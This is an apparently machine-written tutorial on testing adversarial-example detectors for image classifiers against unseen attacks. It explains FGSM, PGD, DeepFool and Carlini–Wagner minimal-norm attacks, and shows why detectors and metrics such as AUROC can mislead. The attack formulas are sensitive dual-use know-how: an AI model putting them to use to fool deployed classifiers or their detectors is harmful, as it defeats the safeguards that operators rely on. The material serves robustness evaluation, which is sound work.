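# Testing adversarial-example detectors on unseen attacks, especially minimal-norm attacks

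## Background: adversarial examples, attacks and detectors

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, misclassify a photograph by changing its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

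A detector is an extra component that labels each input as natural (not tampered with) or adversarial, so that the system can reject the suspicious ones. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tabulated more than thirty detectors. Most had done well against the attacks their designers chose, but an attacker can choose a different attack.

### Scores, boundary and margin

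An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning the top two classes tie.

In a toy example, a greyscale image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is 0.2 and 0.9, and the bottom row is 0.5 and 0.5. A classifier scores two classes, A and B. The score of A is 4 times the second pixel, and the score of B is 3 times the first pixel plus 0.5. The bottom row does not affect either score. A scores 3.6 and B scores 1.1, so the classifier picks A, with a margin of 2.5 and a softmax probability of about 92%.

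Raising the first pixel by 0.3 and lowering the second by 0.4 brings both scores to 2.0. The image is then exactly on the boundary, and the slightest further change in the same direction makes the answer B. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, here (+0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

Strictly, the altered image should count as adversarial only if a person would still call it an A. Human perception is hard to model, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out, so researchers put a limit on the size of the perturbation instead. They start from an image that the classifier gets right, and any wrong answer within the limit counts. Size can mean several things, and each norm measures it differently:

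- ℓ0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

The choice of norm decides which perturbation is the smallest. For the toy image, the cheapest ways to reach the boundary are these:

| Norm | Change to first pixel | Change to second pixel | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
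| ℓ0 | none | −0.625 | 1 pixel |
| ℓ1 | none | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| ℓ2 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | about +0.36 | about −0.36 | about 0.36 |

Changes of this size would be easy to see, but real images are vulnerable to much smaller ones because they have many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued this using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is still only ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

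### Two ways to pose the attack

Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and δ for the perturbation. An attacker can fix the size and go for the worst error, or demand an error and go for the smallest size:

- Fixed-budget attack: maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimal-norm attack: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier's answer at x + δ being different from y.

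In both cases the pixels must stay within their valid range. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. It is most often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) treat the minimal-norm problem as the original definition and the fixed-budget problem as a relaxation that people adopted because the original is hard to solve.

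The usual fixed-budget attacks assume that the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step and shifts every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

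FGSM gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9% when it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. But it cannot stop early if a smaller change would fool the classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, warns that FGSM was designed to be fast and is not meant to find minimal perturbations.

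The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time, recomputed the gradient after each step, and clipped any pixel whose total change exceeded the budget. They also noted that neither FGSM nor BIM guarantees that the classifier will mislabel the image. Some of the resulting images don't fool it, so anyone testing a detector has to decide what to do with them.

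Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same kind of steps but starts at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was too optimistic about PGD as people usually run it, because a badly chosen step size or a vanishing gradient can make it fail. Croce and Hein (2020) responded in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with a minimal-norm attack and a random search that needs no gradients.

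Fixed-budget and minimal-norm attacks end at different distances from the decision boundary. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM leaves the toy image classified as A. With a budget of 0.8, it changes the answer to B with a margin of 3.1, which is more confident than the original answer. A minimal-norm attack under ℓ∞ would have stopped at about 0.36, just across the boundary, with a margin close to zero. A detector that relies on traces of a large overshoot may therefore have very little to detect in the minimal-norm image.

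### Why add a detector

The main alternative to a detector is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues generated these examples with PGD. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their network's accuracy was more than 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Later variants with extra training data did better. According to Xu and colleagues, adversarial training at least doubles the computation needed for training and works best when the developer can generate examples similar to the attacker's.

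A detector can work without changes to the classifier. It also lets the operator respond to an attack. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to base and an online service that spots a malicious client while the client is still searching for an input that works. Spotting the client early matters when the attacker needs only one success, as with malware.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that researchers also turned to detection because most defences that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Rejecting such examples seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner then bypassed all ten detectors they examined, using attacks designed for each.

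### The detectors that recur

A supervised detector learns from natural inputs and adversarial examples from one or more attacks, while a clean-data detector (many papers call it "unsupervised") learns from natural inputs only. KD-BU, LID, Mahalanobis and NSS are supervised and are among the detectors that appear most often in comparisons. Feature squeezing and MagNet are clean-data detectors.

The KD-BU detector (kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty) comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). It is based on the idea that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. The kernel density score uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer to measure how close an input is to the training images of the class the classifier has chosen. The uncertainty score measures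 how much the predictions vary when the classifier runs 50 times, each time with a random subset of its units switched off. The density score should catch examples that are far from the class they imitate, and the uncertainty score should catch examples near the decision boundary. An example that is close to the wrong class and well away from the boundary is hard to detect with either score.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours; in a solid cloud it takes in eight times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated the dimension from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an input and its k nearest natural images:

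LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ) over the k neighbours)

Adversarial examples tended to have higher estimated local intrinsic dimensionality than natural images, supposedly because their neighbours come from several regions. The detector takes this estimate at every layer of the network and passes the results to a logistic regression, a simple classifier. Ma and colleagues reported excellent results. In the same year, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that the measure was ineffective on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

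The Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) also uses the network's internal outputs. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the outputs for each class and measures how far an input's outputs lie from the nearest class mean, giving more weight to directions in which natural images vary little. It fits the Gaussians using only natural images, but Lee and colleagues used adversarial examples to train the logistic regression that weights the layers.

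The detector based on natural scene statistics (NSS) uses no information from inside the classifier. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, it adjusts each pixel for the average brightness and contrast around it, summarises the distribution of the adjusted values with a few shape parameters, and passes these to a separate classifier trained on natural images and PGD examples. The premise is that tampering disturbs regularities that natural photographs share.

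Feature squeezing, a simpler method from Xu and colleagues, reduces the number of colour levels in an image, or smooths it, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The two predictions should roughly agree on a natural image. A large gap suggests that the first prediction depended on fine detail that the squeezing destroyed.

Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on natural images, so it should rebuild them well and other images badly, and the detector flags inputs that differ greatly from their rebuilt copies. A second test compares the classifier's predictions on the input and on the rebuilt copy. Meng and Chen left attack examples out of the training data because an earlier detector had raised many false alarms when trained on slight perturbations and had missed slight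 perturbations when trained on large ones.

MagNet also has a second stage, which rebuilds inputs that pass the detector and sends them to the classifier. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the detector is meant for large perturbations, while the rebuilding is meant to correct small ones. Testing the detector alone against minimal-norm attacks therefore tests it on cases that MagNet's designers meant the second stage to handle.

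### Measuring detection

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither number means much without the other. Feature squeezing, for example, caught 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of around 5%, against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

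Papers differ in which class they call positive. Lee and colleagues treat natural inputs as positive, so their "true negative rate" at a true-positive rate of 95% is what most others would call the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one. Guessing gives 50%, and a value well below that means the detector tends to rate natural inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

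Ma and colleagues trained several detectors on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from a one-step gradient attack of the FGSM type and tested them on other attacks. The detector that used only Bayesian uncertainty had an AUROC of 71% on the attack it was trained on, 91% on an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and 2.65% on a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps. Ma and colleagues suggested that the extra steps carry the image far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is even less uncertain than it is about natural images, so the detector rates these adversarial images as less suspicious than natural ones.

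The first two figures did not predict the third. A minimal-norm attack differs from the familiar attacks in the opposite direction, because it stops as soon as the predicted class changes. A detector exposed only to images deep inside the wrong class may be no better at detecting it. It is therefore unclear how well a detector's success on known attacks predicts its success on unknown ones.

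## Setting up the test: what counts as unseen, as a successful attack and as a detection

Before testing a detector on unseen attacks, a tester has to define which attacks count as unseen, which altered images count as attacks, and which detector scores count as detections. Each definition changes the reported result, and a tester who chooses them after seeing the results will tend to choose the flattering ones.

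### How an attack can be unseen

An attack is unseen if it supplied no examples for training or tuning the detector. It may still closely resemble an attack that did. The difference between the two can lie in:

- the algorithm, such as PGD in training and a random search in the test;
- the loss function that the algorithm maximises;
- the norm;
- the size of the perturbation;
- the source model, meaning the network on which the attacker computed the perturbation;
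- the kind of generator, such as a program that warps the image or pastes a patch onto it instead of adding a faint pattern.

Most tests change the attack algorithm. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, trains and tests on different attacks, drawn from FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. But an attack with a new name can be very similar to an old one. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a detector on PGD images and tests it on four other attacks. One is MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the steps and is run with the same budget, step size and number of steps as PGD. Another is AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD. Good results on these two are weaker evidence that the detector works on unseen attacks than good results on the paper's Flow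 attack, which bends the image.

Changing an attack's loss function can also make a detector less accurate. Granese and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clusters, trained a small classifier to separate them, and attacked it using PGD with two different losses. Cross-entropy pushed points into the wrong class's region, while Gini impurity, which is highest where the classifier is least certain, pushed them towards the decision boundary. A detector trained on the cross-entropy points was 71% accurate on points of that kind and 62% accurate on the Gini points. A detector trained on the Gini points was 87% accurate on points of that kind and 63% accurate on the cross-entropy points. The loss was not the only difference between the attacks, because Granese and colleagues gave the Gini attack a budget about four times as large so that both attacks would bring the classifier's accuracy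 down to 50%.

Detection can depend on the attack's norm, as the feature-squeezing results of Xu and colleagues show. Reducing handwritten digits to pure black and white let them detect every successful example from the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only about 56% of those from the ℓ0 version. Rounding erases the small changes that the ℓ∞ attack makes to many pixels, but not the large changes that the ℓ0 attack makes to a few.

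Tests with a new source model are less common. *USAD* (2026) covers the case where the attacker computes perturbations on one architecture, such as a Swin Transformer, while the detector uses the internal outputs of another, a ResNet-18. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) has one test for new attack algorithms and another for adversarial images made on a different network.

Some papers use "unseen" more narrowly. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which deals with adversarial patches, it means that the test patch images were not in the training set.

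Moving from PGD to a minimal-norm attack usually changes the algorithm, the loss and the perturbation size together, so a tester cannot tell which of them caused a drop in detection. Keeping the norm and the source model fixed helps, as does adding a test on PGD with a much smaller perturbation budget, which shows how much of the drop comes from size alone.

### Why a mixture is not a test of unseen attacks

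Designers often train a detector on a mixture of attacks and then report its detection rate on each attack separately. The training data included every attack in the test, so the test is less broad than it looks. The detector may have learned only a separate cue for each attack.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for its own protocols. Its detector records how activity spreads through a classifier's layers as a graph, and a second network labels the graph natural or adversarial. On CIFAR-10, training and testing on the same attack gave accuracies of 97% to 99%. Training on a mixture of six attacks and testing on each of them gave nearly 100%, but Ben Hmida and colleagues declined to call the detector "attack-agnostic" on that basis.

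The stricter NeuroTrace protocol trained the detector on three white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights, and tested it on three black-box attacks, which do not, then did the reverse. Accuracy was still between 97% and 100%. However, the reported figures are consistent with a test set of only 30 natural and 30 adversarial images per attack, in which case one image would change the detection rate by more than three percentage points. All six attacks also used the ℓ∞ norm with a budget of up to 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, whereas Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a budget of 0.04 on the same dataset. We therefore can't infer much from the NeuroTrace results about how well the detector would handle very small perturbations.

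To test a detector on unseen attacks using a mixture, the tester can train it on all but one attack, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every attack. If the mixture contains closely related attacks, the tester should leave out the whole family at once.

Clean-data detectors only partly avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues set their threshold without adversarial examples, but they tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one with the best detection results across their attacks, so those attacks helped to tune the detector.

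### What the attacker knows

An attack can be new to the detector even though the attacker has never heard of the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge:

- None: the attacker targets the classifier and is unaware of the detector.
- Partial: the attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its designer trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.
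- Full: the attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.

Carlini and Wagner begin with a strong attack that ignores the detector. If the detector fails, further tests are unnecessary, because better-informed attackers can use the same images. If it passes, they design an attack that uses full knowledge of the detector. They test partial knowledge only if the full-knowledge attack succeeds, since an attacker who knows less cannot do better. In the partial-knowledge test, the attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the real system.

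The attack in the no-knowledge test has to be strong. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Metzen and colleagues that examines the classifier's inner layers. The rebuilt detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's own minimal-norm attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. Six of the ten detectors they examined did much worse than their designers had believed, even though the attacker was not trying to evade them.

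"White-box" in a paper may refer to the classifier alone. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's cross-attack tests, for example, the attacker has full access to the classifier but does not use the detector. Most tests on unseen attacks work this way, and a good result in them does not show that the detector would also work against an attacker who studies it.

### Preparing the images

The tester should divide the natural images into training, validation and test sets before attacking any of them, and keep every altered copy in the same set as its original. Otherwise the detector may train on another version of a test image and do well by recognising the picture. Ben Hmida and colleagues split their data by source image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used fixed sets of 70%, 15% and 15%, and used only natural training images to compute the averages for scaling the detector's inputs. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine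 Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) note that researchers often break the separation between sets by accident while preprocessing the data. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each.

The tester then checks that each altered image fools the classifier. Some images within the budget do not, so *GAT* (2019) counts only those that the classifier gets wrong, and Granese and colleagues also discard the rest. If the attacker used a different source model, the check has to use the classifier that the detector protects. The tester should also save each image with 8-bit pixel values before checking it, because rounding can push a minimal-norm image back across the decision boundary.

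Failed attempts are worth recording separately because counting them together with successes changes the measured detection rate. On MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, feature squeezing caught 79% of the successful examples but only 69% of all attempts. Xu and colleagues thought it unclear what a detector should do with failed attempts, but pointed out that flagging one can give early warning of an attack. Feature squeezing flagged 20% to 25% of failed attempts, compared with 4% to 8% of natural images.

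An altered image can also be unusable because it has changed too much. Xu and colleagues left DeepFool, a minimal-norm attack, out of their MNIST tests because it made the digits unrecognisable. A minimal-norm attack has no built-in limit on how much it changes an image, so the tester has to decide the largest change that still counts as a success.

### Setting the threshold

The tester can set the threshold using natural images alone. For a false-positive rate of about 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of the natural validation images exceed. Xu and colleagues used this method instead of the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy. They argued that most real inputs are natural, so a detector with many false alarms would be useless for security no matter how accurate it was on a balanced test set.

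The test attack must not influence the threshold, or it is no longer unseen. Arp and colleagues warn that calibrating a threshold on test data easily produces over-optimistic results, and that a separate validation set is enough to prevent this. Reading the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate off the test curve is a milder form of the same mistake. It sets the threshold using only the natural test images, but an operator would not have those images in advance.

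The false-positive rate on new images will rarely match the target exactly, so *PASA* (2024) reports both the target and the measured rate. Xu and colleagues aimed for at most 5% and got 8.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some of this mismatch is due to chance. If ten of 1,000 validation images exceed the threshold, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

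Detectors can be compared only at similar false-positive rates. In one comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues on black-box attacks, MagNet detected 24% of adversarial examples on average and SFAD detected 95%. But MagNet also flagged 0.5% of natural images and SFAD flagged 11%, so these detection rates do not show which is better. Carlini and Wagner recommend that every paper report at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

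### Counting the attacks that get through

After the tester has dropped the failed attempts, the true-positive rate, or detection rate, can be a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, because it takes no account of how often the attack succeeds. The undetected-success rate does. It is the share of all test images for which the attack fools the classifier and the detector raises no alarm:

undetected-success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

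Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the same 1,000 images, all of which the classifier gets right before the attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | 950 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 855 | 600 | 40 |
| Of these, not flagged | 95 | 400 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Undetected-success rate | 9.5% | 40% | 6% |

Attack B is worse for the operator than attack A on both measures. Its detection rate is a third lower, but more than four times as many images get through. Attack C is the least dangerous because it rarely fools the classifier, but a tester who looked only at detection rates would rank it as the worst threat because its rate is the lowest.

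Success rates can differ widely between attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 100 handwritten digits, FGSM fooled the classifier on 46% and the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on all of them. If the tester discards failed attempts, the two detection rates describe different sets of images, and the FGSM set contains only the digits that were easy to attack. The tester can correct for this by reporting each attack's success rate and also comparing the attacks on the images where all of them succeeded.

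*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) uses the same measure for targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, and fixes the false-positive rate in advance. At a 5% rate, the result is called SR@5. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images are classified as the chosen class and the detector flags none of them, or that all of them are and the detector flags 6%. Granese and colleagues apply a stricter rule when they run several attacks on one image. They count the image as detected only if the detector flags every successful attack.

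### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but few operators could tolerate more than a small percentage of false alarms. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUROC of 99% but is useless to anyone who needs fewer false alarms than that. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results show a milder version of this problem. When they removed 13 of the 43 measurements their detector relies on, its AUROC on PGD images fell only from 98.7% to 94.7%, but the share of attacks it caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 93% to 74%.

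AUROC also does not depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose a system receives one million inputs, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the 999,900 natural inputs). Only about 0.18% of the alarms are real, so an operator would have to check more than 550 of them, on average, to find one attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

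The general formula gives the precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, when a fraction π of the inputs are attacks:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. The same problem affects newer detectors, such as those for hijacked AI agents (programs that act through tools such as e-mail). In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. In the earlier evaluations that the paper audited, attacks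 or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compares AUROC with detection at a 1% false-positive rate on unseen attacks. The study concerns network attacks such as port scans and botnet traffic, so its detection rates do not carry over to images. It tested two unsupervised detectors trained only on harmless traffic. One had an average AUROC of 0.88 and caught 10.5% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while the other had a higher AUROC, 0.90, but caught only 4.6%. Zaro's explanation is that harmless traffic includes many odd connections, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than 99% of harmless traffic. The same could happen with images, because some natural photographs are odd too.

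Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, but this would have overstated how well detectors catch new attacks. Four supervised detectors each caught at least 91% of the altered attacks within realistic limits. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, they caught on average only 23% to 76% of that family.

Results varied widely between runs, which these averages don't show. Zaro ran every experiment with five random seeds, which changed the selection of training and test data and the starting state of the models. One supervised neural network caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. Each test had only 221 botnet records, but a small sample doesn't explain the variation for port scans, which had 2,309 records. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught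 more than 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and less than 26% with the other three. A tester who trained it once could have reported either result, so it is safer to train the detector several times and report every run.

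## How minimal-norm attacks find the smallest perturbation

Minimal-norm attacks use a version of the margin that can go below zero. Let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It equals the margin while the classifier is right and is negative once the answer is wrong, so the minimal-norm problem becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) < 0 and every pixel staying in its valid range

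Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a fixed-budget attack is easier. Its constraint is that the perturbation must stay below a certain size, and the attacker can scale back any perturbation that gets too large. In a minimal-norm attack, the constraint is that the classifier's answer must be wrong. No simple correction moves an image to the nearest point where this is true, because finding that point is the problem the attack is trying to solve.

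For a neural network, the problem has no closed-form solution (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, *Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). No formula gives the answer directly, so attacks have to approach it in many small steps. Because f is not a straight-line function of the pixels, the boundary curves and can have several points that are each the nearest in their own neighbourhood. The gradient at one of these points does not show whether a closer one exists elsewhere. The size of any successful perturbation is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest size.

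Minimal-norm attacks take extra work, but one run estimates the classifier's accuracy at every perturbation budget, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) observes. If the smallest adversarial perturbation for an image has size 0.4, an ideal attack with a larger budget succeeds on that image and any attack with a smaller budget fails. Plotting accuracy against budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each point on this curve.

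### The linear case

For a linear classifier the boundary is flat, and a formula does exist. Take a classifier with two inputs, no limits on their values, and

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

At x = (2, 1), f is 5, so the attacker has to lower it by 5. Under ℓ2 the cheapest way is to go straight towards the boundary, in the direction opposite to the weights w = (3, 4):

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂² = −5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8)

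This perturbation has length 1 and takes the input to (1.4, 0.2), where f is 0. Moving any further in the same direction changes the answer.

The other norms give different distances:

- Under ℓ∞, both inputs can change by the full amount. Each unit of change lowers f by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71.
- Under ℓ1, it is best to spend everything on the input with the larger weight. Each unit lowers f by 4, so the distance is 5/4.
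- Under ℓ0, changing either input is enough, so the distance is 1.

In the first two cases and under ℓ2, the distance is f(x) divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself (√(3² + 4²) = 5), the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1 (3 + 4 = 7), and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞ (the larger weight, 4).

A fixed-budget attack with an ℓ2 budget of 2 moves twice as far in the same direction and ends at (0.8, −0.6), where f is −5. The input is now as far past the decision boundary as it originally was from it, whereas the minimal-norm attack stops at f = 0.

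### DeepFool: repeating the linear solution

DeepFool, an early minimal-norm attack, applies the linear formula repeatedly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the classifier as if it were linear around the current input, jump to where the boundary would then be, and start again from there. Each jump is

−f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

where ∇f(x), the gradient of f, takes the place of the weights.

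With a single input value, this is Newton's method for finding where a function reaches zero. Suppose f(x) = x² − 1 and the attack starts at x = 3, so the nearest boundary point is 1. The jumps take x to 1.67, 1.13, 1.008 and 1.00003, getting very close to the boundary but never crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, which here takes x to 0.96 and changes the answer but makes the perturbation 2% larger than necessary.

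If there are more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves towards the closest, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class B scores 4 points below the correct class and class C scores 6 points below, but the gap to B closes by 2 points per unit of distance and the gap to C by 6. The boundary with B is then 2 units away and the boundary with C is 1 unit away, so DeepFool moves towards C. For other norms, it uses the matching dual norm to calculate how fast each gap closes.

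DeepFool is fast because it usually needs few jumps. But each jump aims for the boundary point nearest to the current input rather than to the original image, so the path can drift sideways and end at a boundary point further from the original than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, although the perturbations they found were very small. DeepFool was much weaker against adversarially trained networks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.96 with DeepFool and 0.59 with their own attack.

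### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty for failing

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the condition on the classifier's answer into a penalty. Its ℓ2 version looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(f(x + δ), −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pushes the image towards the boundary, and the weight c balances the two. To find minimal perturbations, the attacker sets κ to 0, so that the second term vanishes as soon as the image reaches the boundary.

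In the linear example, a perturbation of length t in the best direction gives f = 5 − 5t, so the attack minimises t² + c · max(5 − 5t, 0). With c = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0.5, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. With c = 0.4 or more, the minimum is at t = 1, exactly on the boundary.

A value of c that is too large does no harm in this example, but it can in a neural network. The first steps then move quickly towards the wrong class and do little to keep the perturbation small, so the search may end at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using a binary search that repeats the whole optimisation for each value it tries. In their tests, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

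No single value of c suits every image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Searching for a good value makes the attack slow. Trying nine values of c, with up to 10,000 iterations for each, took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card.

Szegedy and colleagues had already used the penalty approach in the first published attack of this kind on neural networks, often called L-BFGS after its optimisation algorithm. Their penalty was the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner explained that this works badly because, when the classifier is very confident, cross-entropy hardly changes at first and then changes very fast. In one of their measurements, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the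 search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Differences between scores change at a much steadier rate, so one weight can work for the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner also needed to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can interfere with optimisation algorithms whose updates depend on earlier steps, so they instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in the valid range, and searched over w. To avoid getting stuck at a poor solution, they restarted the search from random points no further from the original than the best adversarial example so far. Finally, they rounded the pixels to 8-bit values. If rounding undid the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again.

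The parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the attack should go. With κ = 5 in the linear example, the penalty keeps falling until f reaches −5, which takes a perturbation of length 2, the same as the fixed-budget attack above. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that with κ = 0, a slight further change to the image may restore the correct answer. Larger values make the adversarial examples more robust to such changes, but the perturbations are no longer minimal. A paper that tests a detector on "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may have used κ = 0 or a larger value, so knowing κ is as important as knowing the attack's name.

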